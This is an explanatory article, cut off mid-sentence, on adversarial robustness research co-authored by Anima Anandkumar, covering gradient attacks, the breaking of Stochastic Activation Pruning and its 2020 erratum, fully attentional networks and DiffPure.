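# Anima Anandkumar's research on adversarial robustness, from Stochastic Activation Pruning to DiffPure

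## What is an adversarial example, and how is a defense tested?

Anima Anandkumar is a professor of machine learning at Caltech. Between 2018 and 2022, Anandkumar co-authored several papers on adversarial robustness, a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when somebody deliberately tampers with its input. The 2018 paper lists Anandkumar's affiliations as Amazon AI and Caltech, and the 2022 papers list NVIDIA and Caltech. The methods and results belong to the teams, with Anandkumar listed last of seven authors on Stochastic Activation Pruning, fifth of seven on fully attentional networks, and last of six on DiffPure.

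Most of the papers deal with image classifiers, meaning neural networks that take in an image and put out a label. In order of date:

- Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, switched off a random share of a trained network's internal signals every time it ran (SAP for short).
- Kolbeinsson, Kossaifi and colleagues (2019), in *Tensor Dropout for Robust Learning*, put the randomness into a compressed form of the network's weights instead.
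- Feedback connections, loosely modeled on the visual cortex, let a network revise its reading of an image over several passes in the design of Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*.
- Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, searched for the mixture of ordinary image edits that most confuses a model, then trained the model on it.
- Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, trained networks with a provable limit on how fast the output can change near each input.
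- Sun, Cao and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust 3D Point Cloud Recognition Using Self-Supervisions*, also from 2021, worked on the 3D scans that self-driving cars use.
- Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, built fully attentional networks (FAN), an architecture meant to hold up under noise, blur and bad weather.
- DiffPure, from Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, adds noise to a suspect image and removes it again with an image generator before classifying.
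- *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) hardens the software that predicts where nearby vehicles will go.
- Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, attacked that kind of software, and in simulation made a self-driving car leave the road or hit other vehicles.
- Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, repeated a DiffPure-style clean-up many times and took a majority vote, in order to get provable guarantees.

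### The attacker's problem

To a classifier an image $x$ is a long list of numbers, the color values of its pixels. The loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ measures how wrong a model with parameters $\theta$ is about $x$ when the true label is $y$, and it is high when the model gives $y$ a low probability. Training lowers the loss by changing $\theta$. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and raises the loss by adding a change $r$ to the image:

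$$r^* = \arg\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x + r, y)$$

The norm $\|r\|_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any entry in $r$. So the attacker may change every pixel value in the image, but none by more than $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. If the model classifies $x$ correctly and $x + r$ wrongly, then $x + r$ is an adversarial example.

The usual budget is 8/255. Digital images mostly store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker can change every value by up to 8, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. People have trouble seeing changes this small, but they allow a huge number of altered images. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three color values each, or 3,072 values in total. With up to 17 options for each value,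 a single photograph has roughly $10^{3780}$ possible versions, too many for an attacker to try.

The shortcut is the gradient, $g = \nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)$, which gives for each pixel value the rate at which the loss rises as that value goes up. For small changes the loss is close to linear:

$$J(\theta, x + r, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i r_i g_i$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on $r$, so the attacker only has to make the sum large, and each pixel value contributes its own separate piece. The piece $r_i g_i$ is largest when $r_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and uses the whole budget. This gives the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

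$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

The predicted rise in loss is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. It grows with the number of pixel values even though the budget for each one stays fixed, so thousands of invisible changes can add up to a wrong label. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If all 3,072 gradient entries had the same magnitude, the coordinated change would move the loss about $\sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 55$ times as far as a typical random one.

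*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This casts doubt on the explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues, who took the attack's success as evidence that networks fail because they are too linear. FGSM works anyway, but it takes a single large step, and the gradient computed at the start may no longer be accurate by the end.

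Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. If a step raises that red value of 120 to 130, $\Pi$ returns it to 128. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

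The same authors wrote the best-known defense, adversarial training, as a contest between two optimizers:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x + r, y) \right]$$

The inner part attacks the current model, and the outer part trains the model on the examples the attack finds. Goodfellow and colleagues had already done this with FGSM on handwritten digits, where the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD, and their CIFAR-10 model kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. That was a very good result at the time, though the model still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Nie and colleagues object that adversarial training usually protects only against the kind of attack used in training and takes more computation than ordinary training. DiffPure uses adversarial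 purification, which leaves the classifier unchanged and cleans the input before classification.

### What a robust accuracy measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and a stated budget. The definition has to include the attack because testers can't measure the true figure, which is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. An attack gives only an upper bound on that share, and later attacks can lower the bound but not raise it. If one attack leaves a model with 60 correct answers out of 100, and a better attack finds adversarial examples for 30 of those 60 images, the bound drops from 60% to 30%.

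Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. A successful attack within the stated budget therefore refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed attack doesn't prove the claim, because the attack may just have been a bad one.

PGD can fail for purely numerical reasons. Multiplying a classifier's raw output scores by 1,000 changes none of its decisions, since the highest score is still the highest, so the model is as vulnerable as before. But its confidence in the true label is now so close to 100% that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published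 CIFAR-10 model with nearly this problem. Its gradients were zero at almost every coordinate, and dividing its scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that is unaffected by the scale of the model's scores. FAB searches for the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted label. Square Attack uses no gradients and instead queries the model up to 5,000 times. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but one case they got a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. They proposed AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defense, not the ultimate one. The RobustBench leaderboard follows the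 same logic. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes it as listing each defense's accuracy under AutoAttack next to the best known accuracy.

How much the attacker knows also matters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network, its weights and the defense, but not the random values the defense will draw at test time, only their distribution. In an adaptive attack, someone uses this knowledge to study how one particular defense works and design an attack for it, unlike a fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack.

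Certified defenses give a lower bound on a model's true accuracy under attack. They prove that no change within the budget alters the prediction, so no future attack can overturn the result. These proofs usually cover only a small budget. In the 2021 paper on local Lipschitz bounds, Huang and colleagues verified 60.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes with an ℓ2 norm (straight-line length) of up to 36/255. An attacker who changes every pixel value by 8/255 produces a change about 12 times as long.

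### When gradients are hard to use

FGSM and PGD both depend on a gradient that points toward adversarial examples. Some defenses make gradients missing, noisy or misleading, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call obfuscated gradients. The adversarial examples still exist, but following the gradient no longer leads to them.

Randomness is one way for this to happen. If a defense makes fresh random choices on every run, then the gradient from one run describes a network that will be gone on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) gets around this by averaging over many runs. With $t$ a random transformation drawn from a distribution $T$, and $f$ the classifier:

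$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[f(t(x))\right] = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla_x f(t(x))\right] \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x f(t_j(x))$$

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, invented the method for physical objects and used it to 3D-print a turtle that a standard classifier labeled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from varied viewpoints. Averaging over a defense's random choices is mathematically the same as averaging over camera angles.

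Other defenses contain a step with no useful derivative. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) runs the real defense forward and computes the gradient through a simpler substitute. When a preprocessing step $g$ returns nearly the image it received, so that $g(x) \approx x$, the substitute can be no step at all:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

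For example, a defense that rounds every color value to the nearest multiple of 16 has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker applies the rounding when computing the network's output but ignores it when computing gradients. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

Long computations also cause problems for gradients. The gradient through a chain of steps is a product with one factor per step. Over 100 steps, factors of 0.9 shrink it to about 0.00003, and factors of 1.1 increase it to nearly 14,000. Memory is another problem, because the standard way of computing a gradient stores the intermediate results of every step. Nie and colleagues note that earlier work on purification ran into this limit and used attacks without gradients or with approximate gradients instead, which made its results hard to compare with those of adversarial training.

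The 2020 paper on the feedback network tests it with two attacks, one through the output of the first pass and one end to end through all the passes. The end-to-end attack covers more of the network's computation but was the weaker of the two, which the paper attributes to the depth of that computation and to the approximations used for operations without a derivative. The paper rightly reports accuracy against the stronger attack, because the end-to-end attack alone would have overstated the network's robustness.

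One system can also present several of these difficulties at once. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that existing attacks were ineffective against purification with diffusion models, the type of image generator in DiffPure, because of vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness. A conference talk, *A Critical Revisit of Adversarial Robustness in 3D Point Cloud Recognition* (2023), reports obfuscated gradients even in models for 3D scans that were defended with adversarial training, which has the best record of the defenses for ordinary images.

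### Damage that nobody chose

Corruption robustness is accuracy under noise, blur, weather and similar damage that no attacker chose. The common test is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to photographs from the large ImageNet collection, as Wang and colleagues explain. Every model is tested on the same corruptions, so the result is an average over a fixed list, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst case within a budget.

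Robustness to random corruption does not ensure robustness to attack, or the reverse. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise of the same size as their attack, and the error rate on FGSM examples was still 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another, compared with 17.9% after adversarial training. The two kinds of robustness do overlap somewhat, and AugMax uses an adversarial search during training to improve accuracy on corrupted images. Papers also use the term "robust accuracy" for both, which can be confusing. Zhou and colleagues use it for FAN's accuracy on ImageNet-C, which involves no attacker, while DiffPure uses it for accuracy under attack.

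## Did randomly pruning activations protect a network?

Each time a trained network runs, Stochastic Activation Pruning (SAP) sets a random selection of its activations to zero. Activations are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. SAP needs no retraining, so it is much easier to add than adversarial training. But it did not protect the network, and an attack published in 2020 cut accuracy to 0.1%. A well-known paper had already declared SAP broken in 2018, though its evidence came from an attack on a faulty implementation of it.

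### The argument from game theory

Dhillon and colleagues describe defense as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution $\rho$ over the permitted changes $r$, and the defender chooses a distribution $\pi$ over altered versions $\theta'$ of the network. The attacker wants the average loss high and the defender wants it low:

$$\min_\pi \max_\rho \; \mathbb{E}\left[J(\theta', x + r, y)\right]$$

In games like this the best strategy is generally random, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a defender has two networks, and one change to the image fools only network A while another fools only network B. If the defender always uses A, an attacker who knows this wins every time. If the defender flips a coin to choose the network, either change works only half the time.

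The coin flip helps only because the two networks have different weaknesses. If a single change fools both, choosing between them at random doesn't help the defender, and adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. SAP's versions all come from the same trained network, so their weaknesses probably overlap. The argument is also about the best random strategy, while SAP draws from a distribution set by a fixed formula. Dhillon and colleagues don't show that this formula solves the game or comes close.

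Experiments in "Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense" suggest that randomness alone isn't enough. The researchers tried adding random noise to the weights and to the activations, scaling both at random, and pruning the weights with SAP's sampling formula. None of these random strategies gave the network any clear robustness. The paper calls the reason SAP did better "an open question".

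### How SAP chooses what to prune

In a layer with activations $h_1, h_2, \dots$, SAP gives each one a probability proportional to its size:

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_k |h_k|}$$

It then makes $r$ random draws from the layer (here $r$ is a number of draws, no longer the attacker's change). The draws are with replacement, so the same activation can come up several times. Any activation that never comes up becomes zero. The chance of missing activation $j$ on every draw is $(1-p_j)^r$, which makes its chance of survival $1-(1-p_j)^r$. SAP divides each survivor by that chance:

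$$h_j \rightarrow \frac{h_j}{1-(1-p_j)^r}$$

For a layer with activations 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four draws, this gives:

| Activation | Probability per draw | Chance of survival | Value if it survives | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.870 | 4.60 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.760 | 3.95 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.590 | 3.39 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.344 | 2.91 | 1 |

If the draws pick the first activation twice and the second and third once each, the layer passes on 4.60, 3.95, 3.39 and 0. Over many runs, each activation's average equals its value before pruning. On average, about 2.6 of the four activations survive, even though there are four draws. SAP-100, the main version in the paper, also uses as many draws as activations in every layer.

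Dropout, an older technique usually used during training, also zeroes random activations and scales up the rest, but it gives every activation the same chance of being zeroed. This damages a finished network more than SAP does, because losing a large activation changes the output more than losing a small one. In the example, dropout that kept the same number of activations on average would give the four values a total variance of 16.8, compared with 9.9 for SAP. Dhillon and colleagues tested dropout both on the finished network and on networks trained with it, and found that it added little or no robustness.

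Keeping the averages unchanged preserves accuracy, but it makes it less clear how SAP could protect a network. SAP's final prediction is an average over several runs. If the network were linear, that average would approach the original network's output, and SAP would have the same adversarial examples. Real networks aren't linear, so the two can differ. For example, an activation that is 0 half the time and 2 half the time averages 1, but if the next layer subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero, its output averages 0.5 instead of the 0 it would be without pruning. If SAP gave any real protection, it had to come from differences like this, and not just from randomness making the gradients harder to use.

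### The original tests

Dhillon and colleagues trained a small network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 and attacked it first with FGSM, the single-step attack. To attack SAP, they averaged the gradient over 100 random runs. SAP-100 was more accurate than the undefended network by 12.2, 16.3 and 12.8 percentage points at perturbation budgets of 1, 2 and 4 (out of 255), but 6.5 points less accurate on unaltered images.

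They also ran an iterative attack, which moved each pixel value by 1 per step and averaged ten runs at each step. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Network attacked | Source of the gradients | Budget 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended network | 89.8 | 66.3 | 50.1 | 31.0 |
| SAP-100 | SAP-100 | 83.3 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 76.7 |
| SAP-100 | Undefended network | 83.3 | 75.2 | 67.0 | 50.8 |

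An attack with a budget of 4 lowers SAP's accuracy by only 6.6 points when it uses SAP's own gradients, but by 32.5 points when it uses gradients from the undefended network. An attack that takes the defense into account should do better, not worse, than one that ignores it. The most likely explanation is that SAP's gradients were too noisy to follow, and the paper similarly describes iterative attacks on SAP as noisier and more computationally demanding than attacks on the undefended network. If so, the 76.7% accuracy mostly reflects the weakness of the attack.

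An attacker who knows about SAP also has the underlying network and can use whichever gradients work better, so these results support a robust accuracy of at most 50.8% at a budget of 4. That is well above the undefended network's 31.0%, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the attack on the undefended network was built for that network, while the attack on SAP was built for a different one.

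Other details in the paper also suggest that the attacks were too weak. Accuracy kept falling as the attacker averaged more runs, up to 1,000, the most tested. One gradient for a batch of 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight GPUs, and averaging 1,000 took about six hours, so there was a practical reason to stop there. The iterative attack also took only four steps at a budget of 4.

Dhillon and colleagues also combined SAP with adversarial training. The combination was nearly 8 points more accurate than adversarial training alone at the large budgets of 16 and 32, and about as accurate at small ones. They then tested SAP on agents that play Atari games. Without an attack, SAP lowered the agents' scores in all six games, by between 4.5% and 65.8%. Under attack, it nearly always raised them, by 3,426% in Bowling. That increase is probably due more to how low the undefended agent's score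 had fallen than to how well the agent played with SAP. Like the other tests of SAP, these depend on attacks that may have been poor.

### The 2018 attack

The ICLR machine learning conference announced its accepted papers in January 2018. Three days later, Anish Athalye, then a first-year graduate student at MIT, wrote on a webpage that seven of the new defenses were broken, as Tom Simonite reported in WIRED that March (*AI has a hallucination problem that's proving tough to fix*). Athalye and colleagues followed with a paper that won a best paper award at the ICML conference that year.

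"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. One of the six was PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model before classification, as DiffPure later did. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 46% when each pixel value could change by up to 0.031 (8/256) on a scale from 0 to 1, but the new attack reduced this to 9%. The two defenses that held up both used adversarial training.

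Against SAP, Athalye and colleagues used EOT, averaging the gradient over ten random runs at every step. Accuracy fell to 9% at a budget of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) lists the settings as 500 steps of ten runs each, or 5,000 gradients per image. The SAP paper's iterative test used 40 at a budget of 4.

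The attackers also had to fix exploding gradients, which occur because SAP sometimes divides by numbers very close to zero. If an activation with a one-in-a-million chance of survival survives, SAP multiplies it by a million. The activation was tiny, so the result is a normal size, but the gradient passing through it can also grow a million times. These exploding gradients may partly answer the open question of why SAP did better than other kinds of randomness. When the same formula prunes weights, the gradient is multiplied by both the tiny weight and the huge factor, which cancel out.

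Athalye and colleagues were less careful in describing SAP's original tests. They write that the evaluation used only a single gradient step, and they imply that the gradient came from a single random run. This is wrong about the published SAP paper, which includes an iterative test and averages its gradients throughout. The attackers may have been working from an earlier draft, since their webpage went up only three days after the acceptances, but the claim is still in the final version of their paper, from July 2018. Their broader complaint, that the tests were too weak, was fair.

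Their list of warning signs is more useful. Each describes a result that shouldn't occur if the attack is working properly:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does better than a white-box attack.
- With an unlimited budget, the attack still fails on some images. It should always succeed, because the attacker can replace the whole picture.
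- Random search finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack found none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

The first sign appears in SAP's published numbers. At a budget of 2, moving from one step to two lowered the undefended network's accuracy from 56.4% to 50.1%, as expected, while raising SAP's from 72.7% to 80.2%. The number of runs averaged at each step also dropped from 100 to ten, so the extra step isn't the only difference, but the iterative attack was still weaker against SAP. The success of attacks using the undefended network's gradients is close to the second sign, though that attacker had the original network's weights.

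The paper also recommends that researchers testing a defense state exactly what they claim, including the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows, and release their code and trained model. They should attack their own defense with full knowledge of how it works, and do so again whenever they change it. They should not rely on limiting the attacker's computing time, because a defense that takes ten times as long to attack is no more robust if the attack succeeds just as often.

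Athalye and colleagues want authors who try several attacks to count an image as safe only if it survives all of them. Suppose two attacks each fool the network on half the test images, but different halves. Measured separately, robust accuracy is 50% against each attack, but the right figure is 0%. In a conference talk, they describe the purpose of an evaluation as "to FAIL to show the defense is WRONG". They also advise authors to stop relying on FGSM alone and to use more than 100 steps of gradient descent, perhaps more than 1,000.

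Zachary Lipton, who co-wrote the SAP paper, told WIRED that he hadn't examined the analysis closely but found it plausible that attackers could evade all existing defenses. WIRED also reported some academic debate over the details of the attacks.

### The 2020 correction

The 2018 attack was tested on a faulty version of SAP. The attackers had written their own version, which was weaker because it left out the averaging over several runs that produces SAP's final prediction. Against a correct version, the attack mostly failed. Guneet Dhillon, the first author of the SAP paper, and Nicholas Carlini, one of the three attackers, published this correction together in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020).

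Athalye and colleagues had tried one stricter test, in which an attack counted as successful only if the network was wrong ten times out of ten, and accuracy was still below 10%. This doesn't necessarily make up for the missing average, because the averaged prediction can be right even when every run is wrong. Suppose each of three runs gives the true label 45% and a different wrong label 55%. On average, the true label has 45% and each wrong label about 18%.

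Dhillon and Carlini then broke the correct version as well, reducing its accuracy to 0.1%. They used BPDA, computing gradients through the undefended network instead. That network is a natural substitute because SAP's scaling keeps every activation at its original value on average. Using it also avoids the noise and near-zero divisions that spoil SAP's own gradients.

So the 2018 verdict on SAP was right, but the 9% and 0% figures behind it were for a different defense. The SAP paper had come close to the attack that worked. Its iterative test with the undefended network's gradients lowered SAP's accuracy by 32.5 points in four steps. Strengthening that attack didn't require solving the problem of SAP's noisy gradients.

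In a 2018 slide headed "Did we get it right?", Athalye and colleagues wrote that they had reproduced the original claims against the original weak attacks and shown their results to the defenses' authors. They added that they could still be wrong, but that their code was public. Reproducing SAP's reported accuracy evidently wasn't enough to catch the missing average. When a defense's complete code isn't available, an attacker has to rebuild it, and a successful attack on the rebuilt version refutes the original only if the two match. By the attack paper's count, four of the nine defenses had released complete source code, and SAP wasn't one of them.

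The flaw may also affect later work. Gao and colleagues reran the 2018 attack on SAP with only one random run per step and still got a 100% success rate. They conclude that SAP and most similar defenses aren't random enough to stop even ordinary PGD, because an attack with many small steps averages over the randomness. But they used the 2018 attackers' code, which may still have omitted the average. Their result for SAP is therefore weak evidence unless somebody repeats it with corrected code.

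Their theory helps more in explaining why SAP failed. In a simple two-class problem, they prove that adding random noise to the input can make a classifier more robust only while the noise also changes its answers. Once the defender adjusts the classifier to the noise and takes a majority vote over many runs, the accuracy comes back and the extra robustness disappears. The proof doesn't strictly cover SAP, whose randomness is inside the network rather than in the input. But like the adjustment and the vote, SAP's scaling and averaging are meant to recover the original network's answers, and that network was easy to attack.

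## How do FAN and DiffPure work, and what did their authors measure?

Four years after SAP, Anandkumar co-authored FAN and DiffPure, two very different methods presented at ICML 2022. Only DiffPure was tested against adversarial attacks. Like SAP, it is random, so its results depend on how well those attacks handled the randomness.

### FAN: grouping the parts of an image

FAN is a kind of vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It then updates the tokens many times using self-attention, which lets each patch take in information from all the others. From every token the network computes a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$, using three learned matrices. In simplified form, the new token for patch $i$ is a weighted average of the values:

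$$z_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of a token. The weight $w_{ij}$ is large when the query of patch $i$ matches the key of patch $j$. Suppose a patch of dog fur has a match score of 2 with itself, 2 with another patch of fur and 0 with a patch of grass. The weights are then 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, so the new token is mostly a blend of the two fur patches. If the noise in those two patches is independent, blending them cancels some of it.

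Zhou and colleagues think this grouping helps explain why vision transformers cope well with corrupted images. They fed random noise into a transformer and measured how much of it remained at each layer and how many groups the tokens formed. The two numbers fell together in the middle layers. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, removed less of the noise.

They also give a theoretical argument based on the information bottleneck. This is the principle that a good representation $Z$ of a noisy input $X$ should keep whatever helps to recover the clean version $X'$ and discard the rest:

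$$\min \; I(X, Z) - \beta \, I(Z, X')$$

$I$ is mutual information, meaning how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. Clustering is one way to pursue this goal. Each data point gets a soft assignment to the nearest cluster centers, each center moves to a weighted average of its points, and the process repeats. Zhou and colleagues show that one round has the same form as self-attention, with the old centers as keys and the new centers as output. They assume the noise is small and all clusters are bell-shaped with the same spread.

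The match suggests, but doesn't show, that a trained transformer works this way. The derivation needs particular queries, keys and values, while training picks whichever ones classify images best. The evidence from other networks is also mixed. An ordinary vision transformer and ResNet-50, trained with the same recipe, were about equally accurate on clean images, but the transformer scored 58.0% on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C, compared with 52.1% for ResNet-50. However, ConvNeXt, a somewhat larger convolutional network with no self-attention, scored 59.1%, and Swin, which applies self-attention only within small windows, scored 55.4%.

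FAN adds a second kind of attention, across channels. A channel is one position in the token, so a token of 384 numbers has 384 channels, and each channel maps where some feature appears in the image. An ordinary transformer processes the channels with a small network whose weights are the same for every image. FAN also multiplies each channel of that network's output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the image. To get this number, FAN averages all the channels into a single map and uses a learned matrix to compare each channel's map with that average.

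The researchers first tried comparing every channel with every other. This raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 58.1% to 61.7%, and the cheaper comparison with the average map raised it to 64.6% with about half the memory. Zhou and colleagues also added a small convolution to FAN when comparing it with other published models, so the attention may not account for all of its lead:

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on ImageNet-C | Corruption error |
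|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, improved training | 25 | 80.2% | 52.1% | 61.6% |
| Swin-T | 28 | 81.4% | 55.4% | 59.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 82.1% | 59.1% | 54.8% |
| FAN-S-Hybrid | 26 | 83.5% | 64.7% | 47.8% |
| FAN-L-Hybrid | 77 | 84.3% | 68.3% | 43.0% |
| FAN-L-Hybrid, more training data | 77 | 86.5% | 73.6% | 35.8% |

Corruption error is the average, across corruptions, of a model's error rate divided by that of AlexNet, an old network, so lower is better. The "Hybrid" models use convolutions in their early layers and FAN blocks in later ones. The 87.1% clean accuracy and 35.8% corruption error in the paper's abstract come from two versions of the model. The version with 87.1% accuracy had a corruption error of 36.0%.

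The advantage also held in segmentation and object detection. In segmentation, a model labels every pixel of an image, and the score measures how well its regions overlap the true ones. On corrupted street scenes, FAN-S-Hybrid scored 66.4, compared with 59.6 for a SegFormer model of similar size. (Anandkumar also co-authored SegFormer.) The gap was smaller between the largest models, with FAN at 68.7 and SegFormer at 65.8. In object detection on corrupted photographs, FAN-S-Hybrid scored 35.5 and Swin-T scored 29.3.

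All of these results measure corruption robustness. Zhou and colleagues also tested FAN on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, sometimes described as "natural adversarial examples". They treat training against adversarial examples as outside the scope of their work, and without it there is little reason to expect FAN to resist an attacker. In the DiffPure paper's tests, an undefended ResNet-50 fell to 0% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 4/255.

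### How DiffPure cleans an image

DiffPure relies on a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. During training, the model sees photographs with various amounts of added noise and learns to estimate the noise. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020), by Yang Song and colleagues, describes the noising as a continuous process:

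$$dx = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\,x\,dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,dw$$

The first term fades the image toward gray and the second adds random noise. Time runs from $t=0$, the original image, to $t=1$, almost pure noise, and $\beta(t)$ sets the speed. Nobody has to simulate this step by step, because there is a formula for the result at any time, which the textbook-style *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) also gives. DiffPure applies it to a suspect image $x_a$ and stops early, at a time $t^*$:

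$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon, \qquad \alpha = \exp\left(-\int_0^{t^*}\beta(s)\,ds\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues use $t^* = 0.1$ and a model in which $\beta$ rises linearly from 0.1 to 20. The integral is then $0.1 \times 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 19.9 \times 0.1^2 = 0.1095$, so $\alpha \approx 0.896$. The image keeps about 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.322. The model's pixel values run from −1 to 1, so this standard deviation is about 41 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, or about five times the maximum of 8 that the attacker may add to a pixel.

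The diffusion model then removes the noise by running the process in reverse. With a step size of $h = 0.001$, this takes 100 steps of the form

$$x_{t-h} = x_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)h\left[x_t + 2s_\theta(x_t,t)\right] + \sqrt{\beta(t)h}\;z$$

The network's output $s_\theta$, called the score, points in the direction that makes the noisy image more probable, which mostly means less noisy. The last term adds fresh random noise $z$ at every step, but the 100 steps together remove more noise than they add. An ordinary classifier then labels the resulting image. Nie and colleagues used existing diffusion models and classifiers, so DiffPure required no training.

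An example in the DiffPure paper's appendix helps show why purification could work. It replaces the image with a single number drawn from a bell curve, so the whole process can be solved exactly. At $t^* = 0.1$, on average only 8% of a change to the input survives purification if natural data have a variance of 0.01, while 90% survives if the variance is 1. So purification mostly erases changes that natural images rarely show and keeps changes that look like ordinary variation. This helps preserve the picture's content, but it also means that an attacker might succeed with changes that match the variation the diffusion model has learned.

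### What the two theorems prove

The first theorem compares the distribution of clean images, $p$, with that of adversarial images, $q$. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the same distributions after noising up to time $t$, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) \le 0$$

The KL divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how different two distributions are, so the theorem proves that noise brings clean and adversarial images closer together. But it applies to nearly any two distributions, so noise would also bring them together if $p$ were photographs of dogs and $q$ photographs of cats. A purifier should preserve that kind of difference, and the theorem doesn't show that the attack disappears before the content does.

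It also doesn't establish how close the distributions are at $t^*$. Suppose an attacker changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8. The change has a length of $8 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 443$, or about 420 after the image fades slightly. Random noise mostly cancels out along any single direction, and its typical size along the attacker's direction is only 41. The attack is therefore ten times as large as the noise along that direction, even though the noise is five times as large as the attack at each pixel. The noisy image still contains clear evidence of the attack, so DiffPure works only if the denoising steps remove it.

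The second theorem limits how far the purified image $\hat{x}(0)$ can be from the clean image $x$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

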